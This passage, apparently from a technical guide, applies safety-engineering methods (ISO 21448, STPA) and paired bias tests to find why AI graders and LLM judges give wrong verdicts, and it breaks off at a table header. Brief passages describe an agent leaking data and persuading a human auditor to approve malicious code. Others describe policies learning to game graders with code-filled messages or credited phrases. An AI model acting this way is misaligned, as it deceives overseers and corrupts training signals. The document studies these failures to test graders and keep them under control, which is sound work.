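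| Unknown | Nobody has tried a certain phrasing, and the grader would get it wrong | Nobody has tried a certain phrasing, and the grader would get it right |

Developers try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. When they know a scenario is hazardous, they can change the design or restrict the system's use, then check that the change worked. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they have to explore, for example by running randomised scenarios in simulation. Finding one moves it to the known area, but the system is no safer until someone acts on it.

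Nobody can count the scenarios in the lower row directly, so the diagram cannot show how complete a list is. Statistical tests can give some indication.

The search for triggering conditions is one stage of a longer process, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima summarise. Developers first describe the system and the conditions in which it should work. They identify the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable, then look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause each hazard. Next they test the known hazardous scenarios and explore for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they change the system and repeat the analysis. They continue monitoring the system after release and feed new findings back into the process.

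### Steps for identifying triggering conditions

ISO 21448 lists analyses to choose from at this stage. Conrad and Schildbach judged ten of them relevant to a trajectory planner, in this case software that chooses a car's path for the next six seconds on a German motorway. They carried out six of the ten and added a review of road environments from a separate list for planning software.

- **Operating conditions and use cases.** They compared what the planner can do with the situations it might meet. Some motorway sections have no speed limit, and a fast enough car can't stop within six seconds. A stationary queue just beyond that horizon is therefore a triggering condition.
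- **System architecture.** They looked at how the planner interacts with the rest of the car. The planner and the controller that follows its path both correct the car's motion, so a gust on a bridge could set off oscillations.
- **Connected modules.** They asked what the planner would do with difficult input from other parts of the system, such as an object that suddenly appears after falling off a lorry.
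- **Algorithms and their outputs.** They went through the status codes that the planner's optimisation program can return and asked what might cause each one.
- **Boundary values.** They combined extremes, such as the strongest permitted side wind and the steepest banked road.
- **Common triggering conditions.** They borrowed conditions from work on similar systems, including dirty or suddenly missing lane markings.
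- **Environment and location.** They brainstormed motorway situations and warning signs, which added unusually steep slopes and oversized vehicles, among others.

The analyses produced 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies. Several analyses found the same conditions, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people did them all and could have overlooked the same things. They knew of no specific triggering condition for one insufficiency, a numerical failure in the optimisation program. The combinations of extremes also remain suspicions until a large simulation study confirms them.

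The standard calls a suspected condition a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established its effect, as Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*. A list of grader failures should use the same label, so that readers can tell suspected conditions from confirmed ones.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, describe a simpler routine for the emergency brake of a test robot. They begin with the robot driving towards a stationary object on a dry road in clear weather. They then add one condition at a time from a catalogue and discuss with the developers whether it would affect sensing, interpretation, the decision to brake or the braking itself. For each condition, they record the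 cause, consequence, severity, exposure, intended reaction and a possible remedy on an analysis sheet. For example, the robot's laser sensors could detect heavy fog as an object, making the robot brake unnecessarily. Heavy rain could lengthen its stopping distance and cause a collision.

Their sheet defines heavy fog as visibility below 200 metres and heavy rain as more than 7.6 millimetres an hour. Thresholds like these let two testers agree on whether a case belongs under an entry. An entry for a grader should likewise refer to "answers over 600 words" instead of "long answers".

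### Hazard analysis with STPA

STPA begins with the harm and works back to its causes. It treats safety as a matter of control. Controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, give commands and receive feedback, and harm follows when a command is wrong for the circumstances. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
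2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether a hazard could arise because the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
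4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst explains how each unsafe control action could come about. The cause might be a flawed algorithm, missing feedback or a controller's mistaken picture of the process.

The fixed questions in the third stage make it harder to skip a possibility, but they apply only to commands that appear in the diagram.

### From loss scenarios to triggering conditions

A loss scenario may not specify a triggering condition. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) added a fifth step to supply one when they analysed a self-driving car. They chose one hazard, the car getting too close to a pedestrian, and two ways it could happen, with the car either failing to stop for someone in its lane or leaving its lane towards someone nearby.

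The four questions produced 14 unsafe control actions. Graubohm and colleagues set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote human operator, and the other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. They dropped 48 of these, mainly hardware and communication faults, because ISO 26262 covers them. For the remaining 55, they asked what in the car's surroundings could trigger each scenario.

In one example, the car reacts too late to a person in its path because its perception system supplies wrong information. The triggering condition is a low sun, and the insufficiency that connects it to the failure is that the sensors don't handle glare well enough. Recording this link lets a reader check the reasoning and shows an engineer what to repair.

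Graubohm and colleagues linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions. A list therefore needs to store conditions and scenarios separately, with links between them, or it will repeat "low sun" dozens of times. The 18 conditions don't cover everything that could go wrong, because the team included only the main types and used fewer weather categories than ISO 21448 suggests.

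Graubohm and colleagues also found weaknesses in STPA. It starts from hazards but does little to find them. If analysts miss one way that a hazard can happen, they will never write the scenarios that follow from it. Graubohm's team disagrees with researchers who had criticised STPA as haphazard brainstorming, because each search starts from a specific hazard and does not rely only on one person's experience. But the team leaves open how to check that an analysis was thorough, and whether the method can handle a larger system, given that the single hazard they analysed already produced 103 scenarios.

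### STPA on a system of AI models

Mylius applied the four stages to frontier AI (the most capable models). The system is a company that lets a language-model agent do research on the company's code. The company doesn't fully trust the agent, so other models and a human auditor check its work. The design comes from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

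Mylius listed six losses and started from a threat model with 18 hazards, then followed one hazard, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. One of the commands is the security team's order to shut the system down. The four questions give these possibilities:

- The team does not shut the system down when data leaks.
- The team shuts it down when nothing has leaked.
- The team shuts it down too late.
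- The team keeps it shut down after dealing with the leak.

In the loss scenario for a late shutdown, the team detects the attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. Every component works, so a test of the detection software would not reveal the cause, which is a conflict between commercial goals and security.

In another scenario, the auditor approves malicious code because the agent has persuaded them that it is trustworthy. This requires an auditor who is open to persuasion and a channel through which the agent can reach them. Measuring the auditor's accuracy on a set of code samples would miss that channel. The same applies to an LLM judge that reads a response containing arguments that the response is correct.

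Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The demonstration makes this plausible but doesn't measure the benefit. It compares the results with a safety-case sketch that wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and nobody applied another systematic method to the same system. Mylius acknowledges that other methods might produce similar results. As an indication of the effort involved, the paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

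### Both methods applied to a medical grader

Suppose a company trains a policy to answer patients' questions about paracetamol, a common painkiller. An LLM grader checks whether each answer states the maximum daily dose and warns people with liver disease. This grader and its failures are invented to illustrate the methods.

Under ISO 21448, the team starts by defining the operating conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that general-purpose models are hard to assess partly because nobody has defined the conditions in which they should work. It recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use. For a grader, the team might specify English answers written for adults, with no upper limit on length.

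The team then works through the analyses. It reads the requirements and asks whether "eight tablets" counts as a maximum dose. It considers boundary values, such as very long answers. It examines the connections between programs to see whether the grader receives the whole answer. For common triggering conditions, it can borrow from existing lists, such as Scale AI's taxonomy of wrongly credited criteria.

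Under STPA, the loss is a patient harmed by an overdose, and the hazard is a policy that gives dosing advice without the limit or the warning. In the control structure, clinicians write the rubric, the grader applies it, the training algorithm uses the scores to change the policy, and the policy advises patients. Clinicians also review a sample of answers, which provides feedback. The grader's verdict is a control action because it changes what the policy will do. The four questions then apply as follows:

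- **No verdict.** The grader's output is unreadable, and the training program records a score of zero for a good answer.
- **Wrong verdict.** The grader credits "follow the dose on the packet" as a statement of the maximum dose.
- **Wrong time or order.** One request times out, and the training program attaches each later score to the wrong answer.
- **Wrong duration.** The program keeps using a stored verdict after clinicians have lowered the limit in the rubric.

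A reviewer who compared the grader's verdicts with the answers it read would not find the last problem, because the verdict was correct when the grader gave it. The ISO 21448 analyses give more detail on what makes the grader misread an answer. The table combines results from both.

**Illustration: failures of an invented medical grader**

| Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Scenario | Wrong verdict | Consequence |
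|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rubric doesn't say which units count | The answer gives the limit as eight 500 mg tablets a day | Training the policy | False rejection on the dose criterion | The policy learns to avoid tablet counts, which many patients find easier to follow |
| The grader accepts a reference to the dose in place of the dose itself | The answer says "follow the dose on the packet" | Training the policy | False acceptance on the dose criterion | The policy stops stating the limit |
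| The grader treats any mention of the liver as a warning | The answer says only that the liver breaks the drug down | Comparing models on a benchmark | False acceptance on the liver criterion | The published score overstates how safe the answers are |
| The program sends the grader only the first 500 words | The liver warning comes at the end of a longer answer | Checking answers before patients see them | False rejection on the liver criterion | The system withholds a sound answer |
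| Stored verdicts don't expire | Clinicians lower the limit after the grader has scored the answer | Retesting a released model | False acceptance on the dose criterion | The model continues to give the old limit |

A better language model would probably fix only the failures involving the packet and the mention of the liver. The tablet problem needs a clearer rubric, and the other two need changes to the surrounding program.

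If the company also trained the policy on the grader's liver verdicts, the policy might learn to mention the liver without giving a warning. If this were a real grader, all five conditions would remain potential triggering conditions until someone tested them.

### The cost of combining conditions

The table lists conditions one at a time, but some failures, like the late-braking car, occur only when two or more combine. Suppose the team describes each answer by eight factors: how it states the dose, how it words the liver warning, where the warning appears, the answer's length, format and language, the type of patient, and the model that wrote it. With four levels for each factor, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible scenarios. At two minutes per reference judgment, a clinician would need nearly 2,200 hours to judge them all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

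Conrad and Schildbach had the same problem with their planner. There were too many combinations to analyze, so they considered only pairs of extreme values and left most other parameters at ordinary values. If each of the grader's eight factors has one ordinary level and three unusual ones, this approach takes 252 tests, because there are 28 pairs of factors and nine combinations of unusual levels for each pair. Adding one unusual condition at a time, as in the robot study, takes 24 tests plus an ordinary case for comparison.

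A team can cover all pairs with fewer tests if it varies every factor in each test. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, and each test can include only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests.

Sixteen tests are not quite enough to cover every pair of levels for eight factors. Each pair would have to appear exactly once, so no two tests could match on more than one factor. Each level would appear in four tests, so any test would share each of its eight levels with three others. Those 24 tests would all have to be different, but only 15 others exist. By the same reasoning, 16 tests can cover every pair for at most five factors.

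| Choice of tests | Number of tests | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual level at a time | 25 | Those that need two unusual levels |
| Two unusual levels at a time | 252 | Those that need three unusual levels |
| Every pair of levels, with all factors varying | At least 16 | Some that need three particular levels |
| Every combination of three levels, with all factors varying | At least 64 | Some that need four particular levels |
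| Every scenario | 65,536 | Those that depend on a factor outside the eight |

The grader might miss the liver warning only when the answer is long, in Spanish and laid out as a table. A set of 16 tests that covers every pair of levels could easily miss this failure, because it includes at most a quarter of the 64 combinations for any three factors. Failures are also harder to explain with such a set, because each test combines several unusual features. Testing one condition at a time takes few tests and makes the cause clearer, but it can't find interactions.

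Software from Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues combines conditions with a simple rule. It builds "heavy snow during night-time" from separate entries for snow and night, and where both limit the same quantity, such as the amount of light, it uses the stricter limit. This is reasonable for setting up a driving simulation, but there is no equivalent rule for predicting a grader's verdicts. A grader might handle Spanish text and tables correctly on their own and still make mistakes when they appear together.

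The full set of 65,536 scenarios covers only the factors that the team thought of. The grader might also have trouble with answers that quote a patient leaflet. Testing for that would require a ninth factor, which with four levels would raise the total to 262,144. If nobody thinks of that factor, the tests will probably never vary it.

### The objection to methods designed for hardware

Some proposals for assessing AI risk use older safety methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) records how each part of a system could fail and what would happen. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Khlaaf objects that such methods come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure the rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances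 occur, and engineers have to change the design to remove it.

Whether a grader's errors are random or have a specific trigger affects how to calculate the risk. Suppose a grader wrongly credits 10% of the answers that omit the maximum dose. If its errors were random and independent, two runs would both credit the same bad answer only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so a team could cut false acceptances to 1% by requiring both runs to credit an answer. But if all the errors come from answers that say "follow the dose on the packet", both runs will make the same mistakes and the rate will stay at 10%. A fault tree that multiplied the two probabilities would understate the risk tenfold. One real judge favoured answers in one position and was almost perfectly consistent across runs, so repeating its runs would not remove those errors.

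Khlaaf still accepts that FMEA can find defects in individual components if it is part of a wider assessment. Fault trees can also be useful without the assumption of random faults. Czarnecki and Kuwajima built theirs from patterns of errors, such as an object detector repeatedly missing an obstacle, and worked back from dangerous driving to the patterns that would cause it. An auditor could do the same for a grader, starting with a policy that omits the maximum dose and asking which repeated false acceptances would train it to do so.

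ISO 21448 and STPA mostly avoid the problem with random faults. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the circumstances in which a systematic failure recurs. STPA does not require any component to have failed, and Khlaaf lists it among the techniques needed to analyse interactions between parts of a system.

Khlaaf also objects that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and neither method overcomes this. An engineer who knows how a laser sensor works can predict that fog will disturb it, but nobody can tell from an LLM judge's design that it will mistake "the liver breaks the drug down" for a warning. Mylius uses STPA to analyse the system around a model and leaves the processes inside the model to interpretability research. To fill in the table's insufficiency column for a real grader, the team would still need examples of that grader's errors.

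Under ISO 21448, developers estimate how likely each hazard is so that they can compare the risk with what they consider acceptable. Likelihood is harder to estimate for a grader used in training than for a car. Fog doesn't become more common because a car handles it badly, but a policy can learn to produce the phrases that its grader wrongly credits, so a failure rate estimated before training may be far too low by the end.

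### No mature method for finding triggering conditions

Researchers in automated driving admit that they have not solved the problem. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, states that "no mature methodology exists to systematically identify triggering conditions". Wan proposes a solution and so has some incentive to stress the gap, but more established researchers report similar difficulties. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that ISO 21448 recommends analysing a system's architecture for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method for doing so. Conrad and Schildbach brainstormed part of their list and knew of no database of common triggering conditions for trajectory planners. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues say that the real world contains infinitely many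 triggering conditions, which people cannot cover by hand.

Several teams are therefore trying to automate the work. Wan built an ontology (a structured map of scenarios, insufficiencies, dangerous manoeuvres and the connections between them) and a tool that uses it to generate triggering conditions. Such a tool can work through combinations a person would overlook, but someone still has to put the right elements into the map.

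Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one language model to write scenarios for an autonomous system from descriptions of its requirements, design and surroundings, and a second to criticise them. A simulator then runs the scenarios, and the results guide the next round. Hodge and colleagues report that this finds more edge cases and hazards than the baselines they tried. They see it as a complement to STPA, which can generate a great many scenarios, only a few of them edge cases.

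A language model could write unusual medical answers for a grader to judge in the same way, but checking the grader's verdicts would be harder. A simulator can measure whether a robot kept a safe distance from an obstacle, but each new medical answer needs a reference judgment. If another language model supplies that judgment, it may make the same mistakes as the grader.

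## Testing whether a suspected condition causes wrong verdicts

Scenario analysis may lead a team to suspect, for example, that a medical grader misreads answers laid out as tables. To test this, the team can take an answer in prose, make a copy that differs only in layout, and compare the grader's verdicts on the two. This paired test removes most of the other differences, such as length, subject or the model that wrote the answers, that could affect a comparison of error rates on separate sets of table and prose answers.

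### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) presents it as a way around the "oracle problem", the difficulty of telling correct results from incorrect ones. A tester may not know the right score for an essay, but does know that adding a blank line shouldn't change it. *SANE* (2026) automates such tests for individual LLM judges.

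A test needs edits that should reverse the verdict as well as harmless ones. For instance, deleting the maximum dose from a medical answer should turn a pass into a fail. If a test used only harmless edits, a grader that passes everything would look perfectly robust because its verdict would never change.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation tool that makes both kinds of edit. In one experiment, the tool altered records of AI agents responding to harmful requests so that 16 records should pass a rubric and 16 should fail. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of the first group correctly but only 11 of the second, missing nearly a third of the violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more often too strict, judging 12 of the first group and 14 of the second correctly. Harmless edits alone would not have revealed Claude's leniency.

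### A worked example with 500 pairs

Suppose the team collects 500 prose answers that all state the maximum dose correctly, and rewrites a copy of each as a table. The grader should pass all 1,000, but it rejects 60 of the prose answers and 90 of the tables.

| | Copy passed | Copy rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passed | 395 | 45 | 440 |
| Original rejected | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 410 | 90 | 500 |

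The layout changed 60 verdicts, 45 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If tables had no effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the team would expect about 30 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 30² / 60 = 15

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 in about 5% of such tests, and a value of 15 or more in only about one in 10,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. (With very few changed verdicts this approximation is poor, and the team should calculate the exact probability, as for coin tosses.)

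The 440 pairs with matching verdicts don't enter the formula. A grader's ordinary inconsistency rarely produces a false result, because random changes go in both directions about equally. But the pairs have to be independent. Fifty answers in ten layouts each would also make 500 pairs, but one odd answer could account for ten of the changed verdicts.

### Testing many conditions

If a team tests 40 harmless conditions at the 5% level, it should expect to confirm about two of them by chance (40 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false confirmation is 87%.

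One remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 conditions, each must then pass at the 0.125% level, which raises the threshold for McNemar's statistic from 3.84 to about 10.4. The table layout, at 15, still passes, but some weaker real effects will not. Another remedy is to retest every apparent success on new pairs. On average, only about 0.1 of the two false confirmations would pass a second test at 5%.

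The count has to include conditions the team tried and dropped, as well as second attempts with a reworded edit. It can grow quickly when a program proposes the conditions. BiasScope, an automated search for judge biases, puts its candidate biases through a validation step.

### Equivalent rewrites of mathematics answers

Answer checkers are the easiest graders to test this way, because the correct verdict can be determined mathematically. Xin's audit, cited by Gupta and Joshi, applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were identical in meaning to the reference answer.

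| Checker configuration | Equivalent rewrites tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 28,570 | 95.2% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (a typesetting notation) | 31,266 | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% |

The totals differ because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle. The plain-expression version rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, but these rejections don't count against it. So the acceptance rates weren't all measured on the same questions, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The range also depends on which answers are included. Without the 2,000 that Xin generated artificially, acceptance ran from 57.5% to 88.3%.

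The individual findings still hold. If a checker gives the same verdict every time, a single rejected rewrite proves that the failure exists, without a significance test. The percentages measure how common the failure is among Xin's rewrites, but real models don't produce those rewrites in equal proportions.

### How CALM injects biases

No one can prove which verdict on an open-ended answer is right, so tests of LLM judges rely on edits that should not change the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework called CALM and uses it to test six judges for 12 biases.

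| Bias | How CALM tests for it |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | Lengthens an answer without improving it |
| Authority | Adds an invented citation |
| Sentiment | Rewrites an answer in an emotional tone |
| Fallacy oversight | Gives an answer faulty reasoning |
| Position | Swaps the order of the answers |
| Compassion fade | Names the models that wrote the answers |
| Bandwagon | Says that most people prefer one answer |
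| Distraction | Adds an irrelevant fact about an answer's author |
| Diversity | States an author's identity, such as "female" |
| Refinement awareness | Shows that an answer is a revision |
| Chain of thought | Asks the judge to solve the problem first |
| Self-enhancement | Compares the judge's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores |

For most of the biases, Ye and colleagues report the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the edit. They also ran the judges twice on unedited pairs, which shows how often verdicts change without an edit. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.5% of its verdicts when told an author's identity and 85.6% on a repeat, so the test shows no sign of an effect. Claude 3.5 kept only 61.0% when told that most people preferred one answer, compared with 91.5% on a repeat. An emotional tone had a large effect on all six judges, which kept 65.1% to 80.4% of their verdicts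 on factual questions, compared with at least 97% on repeats.

However, a changed verdict can be an improvement. Rewriting the better answer in emotional language tended to lower the judges' accuracy, while rewriting the worse answer that way tended to raise it, apparently because the judges disliked emotional language.

The self-enhancement measure also doesn't show whether a judge scored its own answers too high or too low. It divides the judge's average score for its own answers by other judges' average for the same answers, and reports the distance from 1. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 where others gave 6.58, a gap of 16.1%. ChatGPT's gap was 8.9%, larger than Claude's, but ChatGPT scored its own answers lower than others did, 5.21 against 5.72. A judge that gives high scores to all answers would also get a high ratio.

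### How JudgeBiasBench injects biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that CALM mixes biases with plain mistakes. A judge that overlooks faulty reasoning has misjudged an answer's quality rather than been swayed by something irrelevant. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, sorts 12 biases into four dimensions and starts from pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one.

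| Dimension | Biases | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | A model removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one |
| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | Add a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, or a "let me think" remark just before it |
| Presentation | Position | Put the worse answer first |
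| Diversity | Gender, race | Begin the better answer with a statement of identity |

Zhou and colleagues measure the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. In the invented test of tables, this would be 45 of 440, or 10.2%. Across 18 judges and reward models, averages ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, which was trained specifically for judging. Length, position and attractive formatting persistently caused errors. Reward models were especially sensitive to identity, and one reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts when the better answer began with a statement of race.

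This measure leaves out wrong verdicts that become right, so a judge that is merely inconsistent will score above zero. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 71.7% of the original pairs right and 61.4% of the edited ones, a fall of about 10 points. Its bias score of 26.9% implies that about 19% of all its verdicts went from right to wrong, so about 9% must have gone from wrong to right. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell how many of these changes were due to inconsistency.

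Zhou and colleagues then trained the same model to resist the biases, and its score fell to 10.8%. But the model was more accurate on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). In the training data, the added style and identity cues always appeared in the worse answer, so the model may have learned to mark down answers that contain them. Adding the cues to the better answer would test this.

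### Changing the style of harmful answers

Safety classifiers need the same kind of test. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 50 harmful and 50 safe answers as bullet points, as news and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases. The stories caused the most wrong verdicts. The table converts the published rates into counts.

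| Classifier | Harmful answers missed: original → story | Safe answers flagged: original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

HarmBench's rate of missed harm rose from 0.12 to 0.36. WildGuard's accuracy fell only slightly, from 93% to 91%, because it missed five more harmful answers but flagged three fewer safe ones.

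With 50 harmful answers, though, the evidence for some of these effects is weak. Even if every changed verdict behind WildGuard's five extra misses went in the same direction, chance would produce a split that lopsided 6.25% of the time. HarmBench's 12 extra misses are much harder to attribute to chance, with a probability between about 0.05% and 2%. The exact figure depends on how many verdicts changed each way, which can't be determined from the totals. Four classifiers and three styles make 12 tests, so a strict threshold would be about 0.4%, which the HarmBench result may or may not meet.

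Rewording a policy's responses can also show how much of its training score depends on style. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the reward came from a model that scores individual steps of reasoning. Rephrasing the policy's responses eliminated 43% of its gain in reward.

### Gaia2's tests of its own grader

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Its grader compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference sequence. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) wrote unit tests (small automatic checks) for this grader by making edits to the reference sequences that should either keep them valid or make them invalid. Under the grader's rules, a sequence with two independent actions swapped should still pass, while one that replies to the wrong email should fail.

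Such tests are practical to run after every change to the grader. But Froger and colleagues warn that the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that edited sequences may not resemble what agents really do. They therefore also checked the grader on 450 real runs that people had labelled. The grader agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs, compared with 72% for a language model given all the criteria in one prompt. Only 53% of the runs that the single-prompt grader passed should have passed.

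Training exposed another failure in an early version of the grader. On search tasks, the policy learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, and the language model that checked the text accepted them even though they contained no answer. The team stopped this by adding a check on message style. A unit test can now cover this trick, but someone had to notice the trick before anyone could write the test.

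### What can spoil a paired test

An edit may change which verdict is correct. If a paraphrase turns "no more than 4 g" into "about 4 g", a grader that rejects the new version may be right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports that false alarms remain unavoidable even when a language model makes the edits. When Dev and colleagues had a model alter 16 agent records to break a rubric, reviewers had to correct 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety training interfered.

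Using another model to check the edits can introduce a new distortion. For the rewritten answers and identity statements, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference, which left between 291 and 397 of 500 pairs for each bias. The race test lost 203 pairs, although a statement of identity can hardly change which answer is better. Many of those pairs were probably dropped because Gemini already disagreed with the human labels or because the statement changed Gemini's verdict. Since Gemini gets all the remaining pairs right, they may understate the bias of judges that resemble it. Human labels, as in *Know Thy Judge*, avoid this problem but cost more.

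Edits often make an answer longer. If a judge prefers an answer after an invented citation is added, the reason may be the extra length rather than the citation. In the tests for other biases, Zhou and colleagues used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. They applied this limit before rewriting, so it doesn't control for the length that the edit adds.

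The model that makes the edit may also belong to the same family as the judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes family bias as overconfidence in answers from a judge's own family. Ye and colleagues advise against using the same model to write and judge answers. But in CALM, GPT-4o made edits and was one of the six judges, so its verdicts could reflect a bias toward its own wording as well as the bias the edits were meant to test.

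One control addresses both length and model family. The editing model writes two new versions of each answer, one with the suspected feature and one with neutral wording of the same length, and the team compares the grader's verdicts on the two. Any preference for long answers or familiar phrasing should affect both versions.

Finally, the reference judgment may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Random mistakes in the reference make real effects harder to detect. If a tenth of the references in the 500-pair test were wrong, some harmful changes would count as improvements and vice versa. The expected split would shrink from 45 and 15 to 42 and 18, and the statistic would fall from 15 to 9.6, below the threshold for 40 conditions. The test can't detect mistakes that the reference shares with the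 grader, as with Scale AI's panel.

### When to record a condition as confirmed, rejected or unresolved

Before testing, the team should decide how large a rise in errors would matter. It can then calculate the change and a range of plausible values around it. If b verdicts become wrong and c become right among n pairs, the change is (b − c)/n, and an approximate 95% interval extends on either side by

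1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table below applies this to three invented conditions, for a team that cares about rises of 3 percentage points or more.

| Condition | Pairs | Became wrong | Became right | Change in error rate (95% interval) | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer laid out as a table | 500 | 45 | 15 | +6.0 points (3.0 to 9.0) | Confirmed |
| Dose in bold type | 500 | 20 | 18 | +0.4 points (−2.0 to 2.8) | Rejected |
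| Answer in Spanish | 40 | 4 | 1 | +7.5 points (−3 to 18) | Unresolved |

A condition is confirmed if it produces more wrong verdicts than chance would explain, after allowing for the number of conditions tested, and if someone has checked that the edits didn't change which verdict is correct. The entry should include the size of the effect and whether the wrong verdicts are false acceptances or false rejections.

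To reject a condition, a team needs an interval that excludes any rise large enough to matter, not just a non-significant result. The interval for bold type generally meets this standard, but a team worried about rises as small as 1 point would have to leave it unresolved. Small tests rarely justify a rejection. Dev and colleagues used about ten samples for most of their tests, and a grader that fails on a quarter of such inputs would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

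Everything else is unresolved, including a large effect from edits nobody has checked. The entry should list the evidence that would resolve the question, such as 500 more pairs or a second set of human labels.

Each result applies only to the grader version and the kind of output that the team tested. If the team rejected bold type as a cause of wrong verdicts after testing short English answers, it should mark that condition unresolved again when it starts grading long Spanish ones. Each result also covers the condition only on its own, not in combination with others, and new attacks or new models can make a grader fail in other ways.

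## Searching for failures nobody has listed

A paired test can only check a condition that somebody already suspects. To find the rest, researchers have built programs that generate possible conditions and test them automatically. Most prompt a language model for possible reasons a grader went wrong. Others generate many outputs and look for suspicious verdicts, or start from complaints unrelated to the grader.

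### How BiasScope proposes and tests biases

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, describe an automatic search for biases in LLM judges. It needs a judge to study, a stronger model to act as a "teacher", and two sets of answer pairs in which one answer is better. It starts with seven of the 12 biases that CALM tests for, including length, position and authority. Each round then goes through six steps:

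1. For each of the 2,985 pairs in a dataset called RewardBench, the program picks a listed bias at random. The teacher rewrites the worse answer to display it.
2. The judge chooses between the two answers and explains its choice. The program keeps the cases in which the judge chose the worse answer.
3. The judge explains its mistaken reasoning again in more depth, which tends to produce further mistakes.
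4. The teacher reads each case and names a bias that could account for it.
5. The teacher merges similar biases, and the program removes any that are already on the list.
6. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with one objectively correct answer each, to display one candidate bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than it did on the original pairs, the candidate joins the list. The program repeats this for every candidate.

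For example, suppose one answer gives the correct maximum dose of a painkiller and the other gives a dangerous one. The teacher adds "studies show" to the dangerous answer to lure the judge into choosing it. The judge does, and explains that the answer fits better into a patient's daily routine. This explanation suggests a different weakness, a preference for practical advice, which the teacher proposes as a new bias.

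The next round starts from the longer list. The search ends when a round adds nothing, or after four rounds.

### What BiasScope found

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven small open models because commercial ones would have cost too much. The last column of the table shows each judge's error rate, averaged over all the biases the search found for that judge.

| Judge | Biases accepted | Errors on original pairs | Errors on rewritten pairs |
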